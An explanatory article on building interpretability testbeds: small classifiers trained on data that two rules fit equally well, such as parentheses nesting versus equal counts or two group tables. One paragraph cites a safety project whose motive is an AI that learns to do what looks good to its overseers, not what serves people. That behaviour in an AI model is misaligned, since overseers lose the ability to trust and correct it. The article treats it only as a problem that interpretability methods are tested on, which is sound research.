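# Small classifiers trained on data that fits two rules: building testbeds for interpretability methods

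## What these testbeds are and why they are built

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally. To test its methods, researchers need networks for which they already know the right answer. One way to get them is to train small networks on data that fits two rules equally well and hold back the inputs on which the rules differ.

For example, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained networks to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every training string labelled "accept" was properly nested, like "(())", meaning that each opening parenthesis was paired with a later closing one. These strings therefore also had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The strings labelled "reject", such as "(()))", had unequal numbers and so could not be properly nested. The networks learned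 to label new strings of both kinds almost without error. The researchers then tested them on strings like "))((", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested. A network that has learned the nesting rule rejects this string, while one that has learned the equal-numbers rule accepts it, and the training examples don't favour either answer.

### Rules and left-out inputs

A network of this kind is a classifier, which takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, here of two. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using a collection of labelled examples called the training set. A number called the seed fixes the weights' random starting values and the random order of the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different networks. A network's generalization is how it labels inputs that were not in its training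 set.

In these testbeds, a rule is a function from inputs to labels that a person can state in a sentence and compute exactly. For example, NESTED accepts a string of parentheses if it is properly nested, and EQUAL-COUNT accepts it if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The two rules give the same label to twelve of the sixteen strings of length four. Both accept "(())" and "()()", and both reject the ten strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. These twelve strings form the agreement set. The other four, "())(", ")(()", ")()(" and "))((", form the disagreement set, which EQUAL-COUNT accepts and NESTED rejects. The training data comes only from the agreement set.

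An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In most of machine learning, OOD is a loose term that covers anything from a blurred photograph to an X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital. It has a narrower meaning in these testbeds, where the OOD test inputs are the disagreement set, so two named rules contradict each other on every input.

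A network can also follow neither rule. Li and colleagues found a small group of networks whose OOD labels matched a cruder test, FIRST-SYMBOL, which accepts any string that begins with an opening parenthesis. (Of the four strings above, it accepts only the first.) FIRST-SYMBOL does not fit the training data, because it accepts half of the strings labelled "reject", yet these networks labelled ID strings correctly and matched FIRST-SYMBOL only OOD. So the two rules that a researcher writes down in advance may not include the one that a network learns, and knowing which OOD strings it accepts can be more informative than knowing only what share it accepts.

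### Underspecification

These testbeds are possible because of underspecification, which means that the training data fits several rules equally well and so does not determine which one a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and no grounds for choosing among them. They apply the term to the whole training procedure, which is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

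Testing on held-out data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not help against underspecification. The researcher splits the examples at random, trains on one part and tests on the other, so the same coincidences appear in both parts.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how differently models can generalize despite similar scores on the usual test. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the copies were trained on the same standard set of sentence pairs and differed only in their random choices. Their accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, a spread most practitioners would ignore. On pairs that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), accuracy ranged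 from 0.0% to 66.2%.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar failure in which a misleading feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. Winkler and colleagues, whom D'Amour and colleagues cite, found an image classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The most accurate classifier on such data has to use the ink, so one would expect every training run to go wrong in the same way. When the task is underspecified, a network with the desired rule would score just as well as the others, and training produces one or another for reasons unrelated to accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues regard this as a defect that engineers should detect and remove, but it is useful in a testbed. Because both rules fit the training data perfectly, a difference between two networks on the disagreement set can't come from one of them having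 fitted the data better.

### Why explanations are hard to check

Researchers use interpretability methods to try to explain why a network gives the outputs it does. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. In ablation, researchers remove or neutralize part of the network and observe what changes. With other methods, they try to break the network's internal activity into pieces that a person can name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production language model from Anthropic. They extracted up to 34 million of these pieces, called features, including some they associated with deception and bias. They could change the model's outputs by turning features up or down, which is evidence that the features affect what the model does. But they wrote that they lacked rigorous methods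 for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. They judged the quality of a whole extraction mostly by a proxy, the loss they had minimized to produce it.

The difficulty persists beyond that model, and the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics for faithfulness and completeness among the field's open problems. Part of the difficulty is complexity. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* notes that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs at once. Nobody has an independent account of what a large model computes, so explanations can't be checked against one.

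A second problem, which would remain even if the network were simple, is that an explanation can be underspecified in the same way a network can. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation system that turns "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor". Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine word. The neuron could detect doctors, in which case the system infers gender from profession and is biased, or it could detect men, in which case the system is reporting what the sentence states. Both readings fit every training example, so only a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, or a man who isn't, can separate them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, makes the more general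 point that an explanation that identifies a real mechanism should predict behaviour under controlled shifts that leave the mechanism intact and break the competing shortcuts.

### The marking key

The testbed turns this requirement into a procedure. The researcher trains a network on the agreement set, then runs it on the disagreement set and records which rule its labels follow. The method under test must identify that rule using only the network and in-distribution inputs. The researcher scores the method by comparing its answer with the recorded result.

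The interpretability method is not given the disagreement set, because anyone who can feed "))((" to a network and read the label can tell which rule it learned without interpretability. Withholding the set mimics the situation with a large model, where the rival rules and the inputs that would distinguish them are both unknown.

The key records which function a network computes on the left-out inputs, but not how the network computes it. Two networks can both follow NESTED through different internal mechanisms. The key can therefore fully confirm a method's claim about the rule, but can at most partly confirm a claim about a particular circuit.

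Researchers can also create a known difference between two networks by training them on different material. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two networks with the same architecture to turn questions into database queries, one with a description of the database and one without. The network without the description could only memorize, yet it named the right database fields 94% of the time on unseen data. This shows that high accuracy can hide memorization, but the pair is a less clean test of an interpretability method because the networks had different training inputs, and a method might respond to traces of that difference. Networks trained on the same underspecified data may learn different rules even when only the random seed differs.

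### Why the networks are small

The first reason for using small classifiers is that they take little compute to train, and testing a method requires many of them. A method that always returned "NESTED" would do well on a single network that happened to follow NESTED. To rule this out, a researcher needs a model population: many networks trained on the same task with different seeds or settings, some following one rule and some the other. Li and colleagues trained 270, none deeper than three layers. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (2020), an essay built around a miniature dataset, also focuses on the savings from working at small scale, and describes implementing and debugging an elaborate training experiment in a few hours.

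Some small tasks also have so few possible inputs that researchers can use all of them. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, describes a task in which a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 67. There are 67 × 67 = 4,489 possible inputs, and the researchers divided all of them between training and test. With parentheses, this works only for short strings, since there are about a trillion strings of length 40, but researchers can still compute each rule exactly for any string. Because the output is a single label, nobody has to judge whether an answer more or less follows a rule.

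Larger models have their own kind of testbed, the "model organism", a language model that researchers train to show a chosen behaviour so that others can try to find it. Model organisms are closer to the systems people worry about, but harder to get right. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets out conditions for a valid one, including that the behaviour appears reliably and that the model stays about as capable as before. In the experiments in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the training objective and the way of generating the training data changed how easily interpretability methods could find the behaviour, even when it was equally strong. A method's score on a single organism therefore depends partly on how that organism was trained. Researchers can retrain a small classifier a few hundred times and measure how much the score varies, although results from toy models may not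 carry over to large ones.

### Where the idea came from

The design comes from linguistics and is older than its use in interpretability. English speakers turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question by moving the auxiliary of the main clause, which gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" A child who had heard only simple sentences might instead have concluded that the first auxiliary moves, which would give "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that decide between the two rules, yet all learn the main-clause rule, so they must have an inborn preference for rules based on sentence structure. Linguists have disputed the argument ever since. Researchers can test part of it on neural networks, because they control all of a network's training data. Frank and Mathis had set up such a test by 2007.

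McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, established the experimental design that later testbeds follow. They generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words. Every question in the training set was consistent with both rules, which they called MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST, and a separate "generalization set" held the questions on which the rules differ. They trained more than 3,500 networks, with 100 seeds for each configuration. With the same attention mechanism, the median GRU followed MOVE-MAIN on 78% of the questions in this set and the median LSTM on 5%, although engineers often treat these two standard designs as interchangeable. Within one design, networks that differed only in their seed ranged from 17% to 90%.

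Two of their checks are worth copying. They retrained some of the networks on data that did decide between the rules, and these networks learned either rule easily, so the earlier preferences did not come from limits on what the networks could represent. They also ran a second task, on verb agreement, with its own structural rule and its own word-order rule. Every network without a built-in tree structure chose the word-order rule on this task, including the designs that had favoured MOVE-MAIN, so a preference measured on one pair of rules may not hold for another. Most of the networks also garbled their output sentences so often that they rarely produced exactly what either rule predicts, and the researchers had to score the first word alone. Classifiers are appealing partly because they avoid this problem.

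Research on vision arrived at a similar design from the practical side. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, the moons in the other two corners, and the stars were larger. Shape, size and position would each have done the job, and the network used position. For Geirhos and colleagues one of these rules, shape, is the intended solution and the others are shortcuts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) contains a formal version: if $f^*$ is the intended rule and $\mathcal{X}$ the set of training inputs, a shortcut is a predictor $\hat{r}$ with

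$$\hat{r}(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{X}, \qquad |\hat{r}| < |f^*|,$$

where the bars stand for the length of a rule's description. By this definition a list of the accepted training strings counts as a shortcut whenever the list is shorter than the rule, which is one reason to avoid very small training sets. A testbed can drop the word "intended". Neither NESTED nor EQUAL-COUNT is the correct answer, and the researcher only needs to know which one she has got.

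In 2023, researchers also began to look inside such networks. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reused the sentences of the 2020 study and compared three internal measurements with the rule that the networks had learned: the size of the weights, the sparsity of attention, and how closely the internal computation resembles a tree. Only the last singled out the network depth at which the structural rule won most often. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) similarly used the known split of the 100 BERTs into better and worse generalizers to try out a tool that compares the internals of two networks.

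*Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, a 2023 project from SERI MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, gives an explicit AI safety motive. An AI system trained to make people happy might learn to act in their interest or to do what looks good to its overseers, and the two can be indistinguishable throughout training. As a harmless stand-in for this problem, the project averaged images of handwritten digits with images of abstract patterns, paired so that digit and pattern always had the same label. A network trained on the blends reached about 95% accuracy on them. It also scored above 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone, with ten possible labels, so it had learned a good deal of both rules. (The main experiments used a variant with extra training on the separate images, to get a cleaner signal.) A network can therefore learn a mixture of the rules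 instead of settling on one, and the answers used to grade interpretability methods on such data have to allow for this.

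## Building a training set that two rules fit equally well

To build one of these datasets, a researcher starts with two rules and works out which inputs she can safely train on. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) calls the shared design of studies on how networks learn grammar a "common recipe". The version for classifiers adds a few checks and has six steps.

1. Write the two rules, $f$ and $g$, as programs that return a label for any input.
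2. Run both programs on every possible input, or on a large sample, and sort the inputs into the agreement set $A = \{x : f(x) = g(x)\}$ and the disagreement set $D = \{x : f(x) \neq g(x)\}$.
3. Draw the training data from $A$ only, and hold back part of $A$ as an ID test set.
4. Use $D$ as the OOD test set and never train on it.
5. Balance the labels in the training data, and make the inputs in $D$ resemble those in $A$ in length and other surface properties.
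6. Search for third rules that fit the training data, and compute how each would label $D$.

*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) uses four sets of examples for each of several pairs of grammatical rules: 100,000 for training, 1,000 for validation during training, 10,000 for the in-distribution test and 10,000 on which the two rules differ.

The first step excludes a lot of everyday rules. Whether a picture shows a star, for example, is a matter of opinion when the star is smudged or half-hidden, and so is the OOD label. Grammar tasks avoid this problem because a program generates the sentences and records each word's role. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) includes a task in which the network puts a sentence into the present tense. The verb could agree with its subject or with the most recent noun, and both rules turn "My zebra behind the peacock smiled" into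 "My zebra behind the peacock smiles". If "peacock" becomes "peacocks", the first rule gives "smiles" and the second gives "smile", so the sentence moves from the agreement set to the disagreement set.

### The parentheses rules at length six

For a string of $n$ parentheses, let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols. Li and colleagues define the two rules as follows:

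$$\text{EQUAL-COUNT:}\quad o(n) = c(n)$$

$$\text{NESTED:}\quad o(n) = c(n)\ \text{ and }\ o(j) \ge c(j)\ \text{ for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

NESTED also requires that, at every point from left to right, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. The string "())(()" breaks this condition at the third symbol, by which point it has one opening parenthesis and two closing ones.

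Strings of length six can be sorted by hand. There are $2^6 = 64$ of them, and $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ have three parentheses of each kind. Five of those 20 are nested: "((()))", "(()())", "(())()", "()(())" and "()()()". The other 15 form the disagreement set. The agreement set has 49 strings, of which both rules accept 5 and reject 44.

The same counts can be computed for any even length $2m$. There are $\binom{2m}{m}$ strings with equal numbers, and a fraction $1/(m+1)$ of them are nested. This fraction is a quarter at length six and one in 21 at length 40, where the remaining strings, about 131 billion, are available for the disagreement set.

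A disagreement set can be too small to be useful when the strings are very short. For example, suppose a third rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of both symbols, begins with an opening parenthesis and ends with a closing one. At length four, this rule gives the same label as NESTED to all 16 strings, so no test at that length can distinguish them. At length six, they differ on only one string, "())(()". At length 20, they differ on about 19% of the disagreement set, which is enough to distinguish them. A perfect NESTED score on short strings is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nesting.

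### What goes wrong without the checks

The 49 strings in the agreement set would make a poor training set because 44 of them are rejected. A network that rejected everything would be right on 90% of them. At length 40 it would be right on 99.3%, and training would do little to change it. Researchers therefore generate accepted and rejected strings separately, in equal numbers. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, describe a general method that needs only two programs, one to sample accepted strings of a given length and one to check whether a string is accepted. They pick each label at random with equal odds and then generate a string to match it.

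Choosing the rejected strings is harder. Butoi and colleagues point out that uniformly random strings often look so unlike the accepted ones that the task becomes too easy to reveal what algorithm a network has learned. Half of the time, they instead make a few insertions, replacements or deletions in an accepted string. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, on parentheses and counting tasks with three ways of choosing rejected strings. The more the rejected strings resembled the accepted ones, the worse the networks did. With easy rejected strings, a network could keep scoring well after its internal count had broken down, which Dave and colleagues call "an illusion of generalization".

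Editing a string that satisfies both rules can produce one that breaks only one of them. For example, replacing the first and last symbols of "()()" gives "))((", which fails NESTED but satisfies EQUAL-COUNT. A generator that checks only NESTED would add this string to the training data as a rejected string, and the data would then contradict EQUAL-COUNT, so the generator has to check every string against both rules.

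Even one leaked example can determine which rule a network learns if the dataset is small enough. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026), small networks learned 72 facts that left one regularity undetermined, and the researchers then added a single fact that determined it. At the three depths they tried, the networks then answered 77.4%, 100% and 100% of the withheld questions correctly. Networks that trained for just as long without the extra fact answered 10.9%, 3.2% and 2.6% correctly. One leaked string among 200,000 would presumably have much less effect, but a bug that lets one through will usually let many through.

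The strings in the disagreement set also need to resemble the training strings. If they were all longer, a network that followed NESTED at familiar lengths might lose track of the nesting and accept them, and the researcher would wrongly record it as an EQUAL-COUNT network. Dave and colleagues trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on lengths 41 to 500. That design was right for testing whether counting still works at greater lengths, but it would be a bad one here.

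Symbol frequency is harder to match. Every string in the disagreement set has as many opening as closing parentheses, like the accepted training strings and unlike the rejected ones. No choice of strings can remove this resemblance, because EQUAL-COUNT checks for equal frequency.

This pair of rules has another weakness that sampling can't fix. EQUAL-COUNT accepts every string in the disagreement set and NESTED rejects every one, so a network that rejected anything unfamiliar would get a perfect NESTED score. Li and colleagues observed that their networks did tend to reject OOD strings at the start of training, and they suggest this is because the rejected training strings are far more varied than the accepted ones.

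A pair of rules that disagree in both directions avoids the problem. "The first symbol is an opening parenthesis" and "the last symbol is a closing parenthesis" disagree on 32 of the 64 strings of length six, 16 each way, so a network biased toward rejecting would match each rule on half of those 32. The rules also agree on 16 accepted and 16 rejected strings, so the labels are already balanced. But both rules are trivial, so recognizing them is only weak evidence that an interpretability method works.

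### Looking for third rules

At length six, the two rules agree on 49 strings and disagree on 15. Those 15 can be labelled in any way without affecting the fit to the other 49, so $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ different functions fit the agreement set perfectly. NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT are two of them. Most of the rest have no short description and can probably be ignored, but the few that do are serious candidates for what a network will learn.

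More rules fit a small or narrow dataset. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives two examples. In the first, the training set contains every string of zeros and ones up to four characters long, and only "01" and "0011" are accepted. A list of those two strings fits the data as well as the rule "some zeros followed by the same number of ones". In the second, each accepted graph is a single ring with two marked points opposite each other, and each rejected graph is two separate rings with one marked point on each. Checking whether the marked points are connected is enough to label every graph correctly.

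The search mostly consists of listing easily computed properties (length, first symbol, last symbol, the count of each symbol) and measuring how well each one, alone or combined with a candidate rule, predicts the training labels. It should include imperfect predictors, because some networks used FIRST-SYMBOL on out-of-distribution strings even though it labels only three quarters of a balanced parentheses dataset correctly.

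For each rule on the list, the researcher can calculate in advance how it would score on the disagreement set. At length $2m$, the share of disagreement strings that begin with a closing parenthesis is

$$\frac{m+1}{2m}.$$

At length six, 10 of the 15 OOD strings begin with a closing parenthesis, and at length 20, 55% do. Li and colleagues' strings centre on a length of about 20, and they report that roughly 55% of their OOD strings begin this way. A network that rejects 55% of the OOD strings could therefore be following FIRST-SYMBOL exactly, although its score alone looks like an even mixture of the two intended rules. Recording the expected figure beforehand makes this much easier to notice.

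### The published parentheses dataset

Li and colleagues draw string lengths from a Binomial(40, 0.5) distribution (the number of heads in 40 coin tosses). Their dataset has a million training strings, 1,000 ID test strings and 1,000 OOD test strings. Both rules accept half of the training strings and reject the other half. An earlier paper, *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, describes the same kind of choice between a counting rule and a hierarchical one.

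The appendix to Li and colleagues' paper describes a slightly different procedure, which anyone rebuilding the data should follow. Each string's length is $n = 2 + 2B$, where $B$ is the number of heads in 19 coin tosses, so it is always an even number from 2 to 40. If the data included odd lengths, a network could reject those strings by length alone, because they can't have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The million strings are 200,000 distinct ones, which each network trains on five times in different orders.

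Once it has a length, the program generates each kind of string differently:

- For a rejected training string, it picks every symbol at random and discards the result if the numbers of opening and closing parentheses come out equal.
- For an accepted one, it uses a 1980 algorithm by Arnold and Sleep that gives every nested string of that length the same chance. Waiting for one to turn up at random would be slow, since only about one in 170 random strings of length 40 is nested.
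- For an OOD string, it shuffles equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and discards the result if it happens to be nested.

The program also discards any string it has already produced. Li and colleagues note that this makes the strings longer on average, because short ones repeat more often. The effect is much stronger for accepted strings, because only 2,055 nested strings of length 16 or less exist. They can make up at most about 2% of the 100,000 accepted strings, although 18% of the length draws fall in that range. Nearly 70,000 rejected strings exist at the same lengths, so the program discards far fewer duplicates from that half of the data. A short training string is therefore much more likely to be a rejected one. Length predicts the label far too weakly to replace either rule, but a third rule could use it as one ingredient. The program discards very few duplicates among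 the 1,000 OOD strings, so they are also somewhat shorter than the accepted training strings.

Wang and Murfet (2026) reuse this setting in *Patterning* and also describe 100,000 accepted strings, 100,000 rejected strings and five passes through the data. They draw each string as a path that steps up for an opening parenthesis and down for a closing one. The path of an EQUAL-COUNT string ends at the height where it began, and the path of a NESTED string does so without dipping below that height.

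Wang and Murfet also counted near misses among randomly generated strings. About 500 in 100,000 would be properly nested without two extra closing parentheses at the end. In about 3,700, the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, and the path is below its starting height at least as much as above it. So by Butoi and colleagues' standard, most of the rejected strings in this dataset are easy. Wang and Murfet found that adding more near misses changes which rule networks tend to learn, even though both rules reject all of them and therefore still fit the data equally well.

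### Two multiplication tables on the same elements

The second construction comes from algebra. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third. The operation obeys a few laws, including that every element has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S5, and combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A group's multiplication table lists the result for every pair.

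Researchers often train small networks to complete such a table. The network receives two elements and predicts their product, which for S5 is one of 120 labels. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) trained networks on 40% of the entries and tested them on the rest. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the same proportion for S5, splitting the 14,400 pairs at random and leaving 8,640 for testing. The training pairs come from all over the table, and the only natural rule that fits them is the group's own operation.

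A researcher can make the task ambiguous by treating two groups of the same size as two operations on one set of elements. She then trains the classifier only on the pairs of elements that have the same product under both operations.

The smallest interesting case has six elements. Write each element as a pair $(h, k)$, where $h$ is 0, 1 or 2 and $k$ is 0 or 1. The first operation adds the two parts separately:

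$$(h_1, k_1) *_1 (h_2, k_2) = (h_1 + h_2,\ k_1 + k_2),$$

with $h$ counted modulo 3 and $k$ modulo 2. This is the cyclic group of order 6, which works like adding hours on a six-hour clock. The second operation describes the symmetries of a triangle. Here $h$ counts turns of 120 degrees and $k$ records whether the triangle has been flipped over. A flip reverses the direction of turning, so

$$(h_1, k_1) *_2 (h_2, k_2) = (h_1 + (-1)^{k_1} h_2,\ k_1 + k_2).$$

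If $k_1 = 0$, the two formulas are identical, which covers 18 of the 36 pairs. If $k_1 = 1$, they match only when $h_2$ equals $-h_2$ modulo 3, which requires $h_2 = 0$. There are three choices of $h_1$ and two of $k_2$, so this adds 6 pairs. The tables agree on 24 pairs and disagree on 12. For instance, the first operation gives $(1,1)$ for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, while the second gives $(2,1)$.

The same idea works with any group $H$ in place of the three turns, as long as $H$ has a suitable substitute for reversing direction. This is a map $\varphi$ that rearranges the elements of $H$, respects its operation, and undoes itself when applied twice. The first operation, called the direct product $H \times \mathbb{Z}/2\mathbb{Z}$, combines the two parts separately as before. The second, called the semidirect product $H \rtimes \mathbb{Z}/2\mathbb{Z}$, applies $\varphi$ to $h_2$ whenever $k_1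 = 1$. Half of all pairs have $k_1 = 0$, and on those $\varphi$ never comes into play, so the two operations must agree on at least half of the table. They also agree when $k_1 = 1$ and $\varphi$ leaves $h_2$ where it is. If $F$ is the set of elements that $\varphi$ leaves in place, the share of pairs in the agreement set is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{|F|}{|H|}.$$

The formula also gives an upper limit on the size of the agreement set. $F$ is a subgroup of $H$, so unless $\varphi$ leaves every element unchanged, $F$ contains at most half of $H$. The agreement set then covers at most three quarters of the table, which leaves at least a quarter for testing.

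The main published example pairs S5 with A5 × Z/2Z. Here $H$ is A5, the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. The map $\varphi$ swaps two chosen objects before and after each rearrangement, which changes all but 6 of the 60. The agreement set therefore has 7,200 + 720 = 7,920 of the 14,400 pairs, or 55%.

If the researcher trains on all 7,920 pairs in the agreement set, she has no in-distribution test set and can't tell whether a network has memorized the pairs or learned something general about them. Training on a random 60% of the pairs, about a third of the whole table, leaves the rest for testing. Networks trained this way labeled the held-out pairs correctly.

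The pairs in the agreement set are unevenly spread over the table. Training covers all 120 products in each row whose first element is an even rearrangement, but only 12 in each row whose first element is odd. A random 40% split would cover about 48 per row. The lack of evidence about half of the rows may partly explain why most networks trained on this set don't learn either table in full.

### Uneven labels

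In the agreement set of the semidirect construction, every label occurs exactly $|H| + |F|$ times, so the labels are balanced automatically. The table below compares several pairs, the last of which is built differently.

| Pair of groups | Matching products | Share of table | Times each label occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic group of order 6; symmetries of a triangle | 24 of 36 | 67% | 4 |
| A4 × Z/2Z; S4 | 336 of 576 | 58% | 14 |
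| A5 × Z/2Z; S5 | 7,920 of 14,400 | 55% | 66 |
| Z/48Z × Z/2Z; Z/48Z ⋊ Z/2Z | 6,912 of 9,216 | 75% | 72 |
| Z/50Z × Z/2Z; Z/100Z | 5,100 of 10,000 | 51% | 2 to 100 |

Z/100Z is addition modulo 100. It can be compared with Z/50Z × Z/2Z by writing each number from 0 to 99 as a remainder from 0 to 49 plus either 0 or 50. Addition in Z/100Z carries when two remainders add up to 50 or more, and addition in Z/50Z × Z/2Z never does, so the two groups agree exactly when the remainders add up to less than 50. This happens for 51% of the pairs, but few of those pairs have remainders that add up to a small number. The label 0 occurs twice in the agreement set and the label 49 occurs 100 times, while every label occurs 100 times in either full table.

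The researchers who tried this pair of groups never saw a network learn either one, and they suspect the uneven labels are the cause. This is reasonable, but the evidence is a single pair of groups that differs from the others in more than its labels. One test would be to write each number as $2h + k$ instead, with $h$ from 0 to 49 and $k$ either 0 or 1. The same two groups then agree on 75% of the pairs of numbers, and each label occurs either 50 or 100 times. If networks still learned neither group, uneven labels would be a less convincing explanation, because the labels would be much less uneven and there would be more training data. If networks did learn one, the larger overlap could be the reason, and the researcher would have to train on fewer pairs of numbers to find out.

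### Two labels or many

With two labels, every answer a network gives on the disagreement set matches one of the two rules, so a network that guesses will look like an even mixture of NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT. With 120 labels, an answer can match neither rule. A random guess would match each table only 1 time in 120, which makes it easy to recognize a network that has only memorized its training pairs. Neither table is a stricter version of the other, so a general tendency such as rejecting unfamiliar inputs can't be mistaken for one of the rules.

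The parentheses task has the advantage of an almost unlimited supply of new strings, and a researcher can adjust their lengths and the number of near misses without changing either rule. A pair of groups has a fixed table with a fixed overlap, and changing either usually requires different groups or a different matching between their elements. Neither task lets the researcher make one rule gradually easier to detect without changing the labels. That is easier with image features or with parities (whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones).

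## Setting how easy each rule is to learn

When two rules fit a training set equally well, networks usually learn one of them far more often than the other. This can make a testbed unusable, because it needs some networks that learned each rule. The designer therefore needs a way to make a rule easier or harder to learn without changing any labels.

A feature is anything about an input that suggests a label. Its predictivity is the share of training examples on which the feature alone gives the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling swans from bears. An animal's shape is almost always right, so it is more predictive than colour, which fails mainly on polar bears. But shape takes more computation to extract, so it is less available.

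If all the training data comes from the agreement set, both rules have a predictivity of 100%, so a consistent preference between them must come from availability. Training reduces a network's error in small steps, and relying on the more available feature lowers it sooner. Once that feature accounts for the labels, little error remains to push the network toward the other one. Researchers call this tendency to rely on simpler features, when several would work, simplicity bias.

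To use availability in designing a testbed, a researcher has to adjust something she can measure before training and then check that the adjustment has the expected effect. She needs the earlier measurement because defining "available" as "whatever networks end up using" would explain nothing.

### Two features with separate controls

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built a data generator that sets predictivity and availability independently. It first picks a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, then draws two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the "shortcut" feature and $z_c$ for the "core" feature. Each comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on $+\mu$ if the label is $+1$ and on $-\mu$ if it is $-1$. The sign of each number predicts the label.

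The further apart the two bell curves are, the more often the guess is right. If $\rho$ is the predictivity, then

$$\rho = \Pr(y = \text{sign}(z)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{erf}\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right), \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2}\ \text{erf}^{-1}(2\rho - 1),$$

where erf, the error function, gives areas under a bell curve. For a predictivity of 0.9, $\text{erf}^{-1}(0.8)$ is about 0.906 and the mean $\mu$ is about 1.28. For 0.85 it is about 1.04, and for 0.5, which is guessing, it is 0.

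The classifier never receives the two hidden numbers directly. The generator multiplies each one by a random direction $w$ in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification factor $\alpha$, then adds the results:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

Amplification makes a feature's trace in the input larger without changing the sign of $z$, so predictivity stays the same. With the other control, nesting, the generator passes one of the two parts through several layers of a random network before adding them together. The classifier then has to undo those layers.

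Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples at a time and tested them on 900 inputs that evenly covered all combinations of the two hidden numbers. A network that used only the shortcut scored $+1$, and one that used only the core feature scored $-1$. The best possible classifier also partly uses the shortcut, so they subtracted its score from the network's and called the difference the shortcut bias.

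The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut's predictivity was also 0.9, the networks relied more on the shortcut if it was more amplified than the core feature. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one setting that produced a bias, the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification. When both features were equally amplified, networks favoured the one nested behind fewer layers, although Hermann and colleagues averaged only three runs per setting for this result.

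Networks made only of linear units showed little of this bias, and one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives a rough exchange rate. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c.$$

A shortcut with predictivity 0.85 would therefore need about 1.28/1.04, or 1.24, times the amplification of a core feature with predictivity 0.9. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the preference, so 1.24 is only a starting point for pilot runs.

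This generator can't produce two perfect rules, because a predictivity of 100% would require an infinite $\mu$. When both features have a predictivity of 0.9 and the correlation is the one Hermann and colleagues used, the features point to opposite labels on about 12% of the training examples. To get an agreement set, a designer can discard every example on which either sign is wrong. Both rules then fit the remaining examples perfectly, and the discarded combinations of signs supply the disagreement set. The designer can still adjust the amplification.

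### Colour, shape and texture

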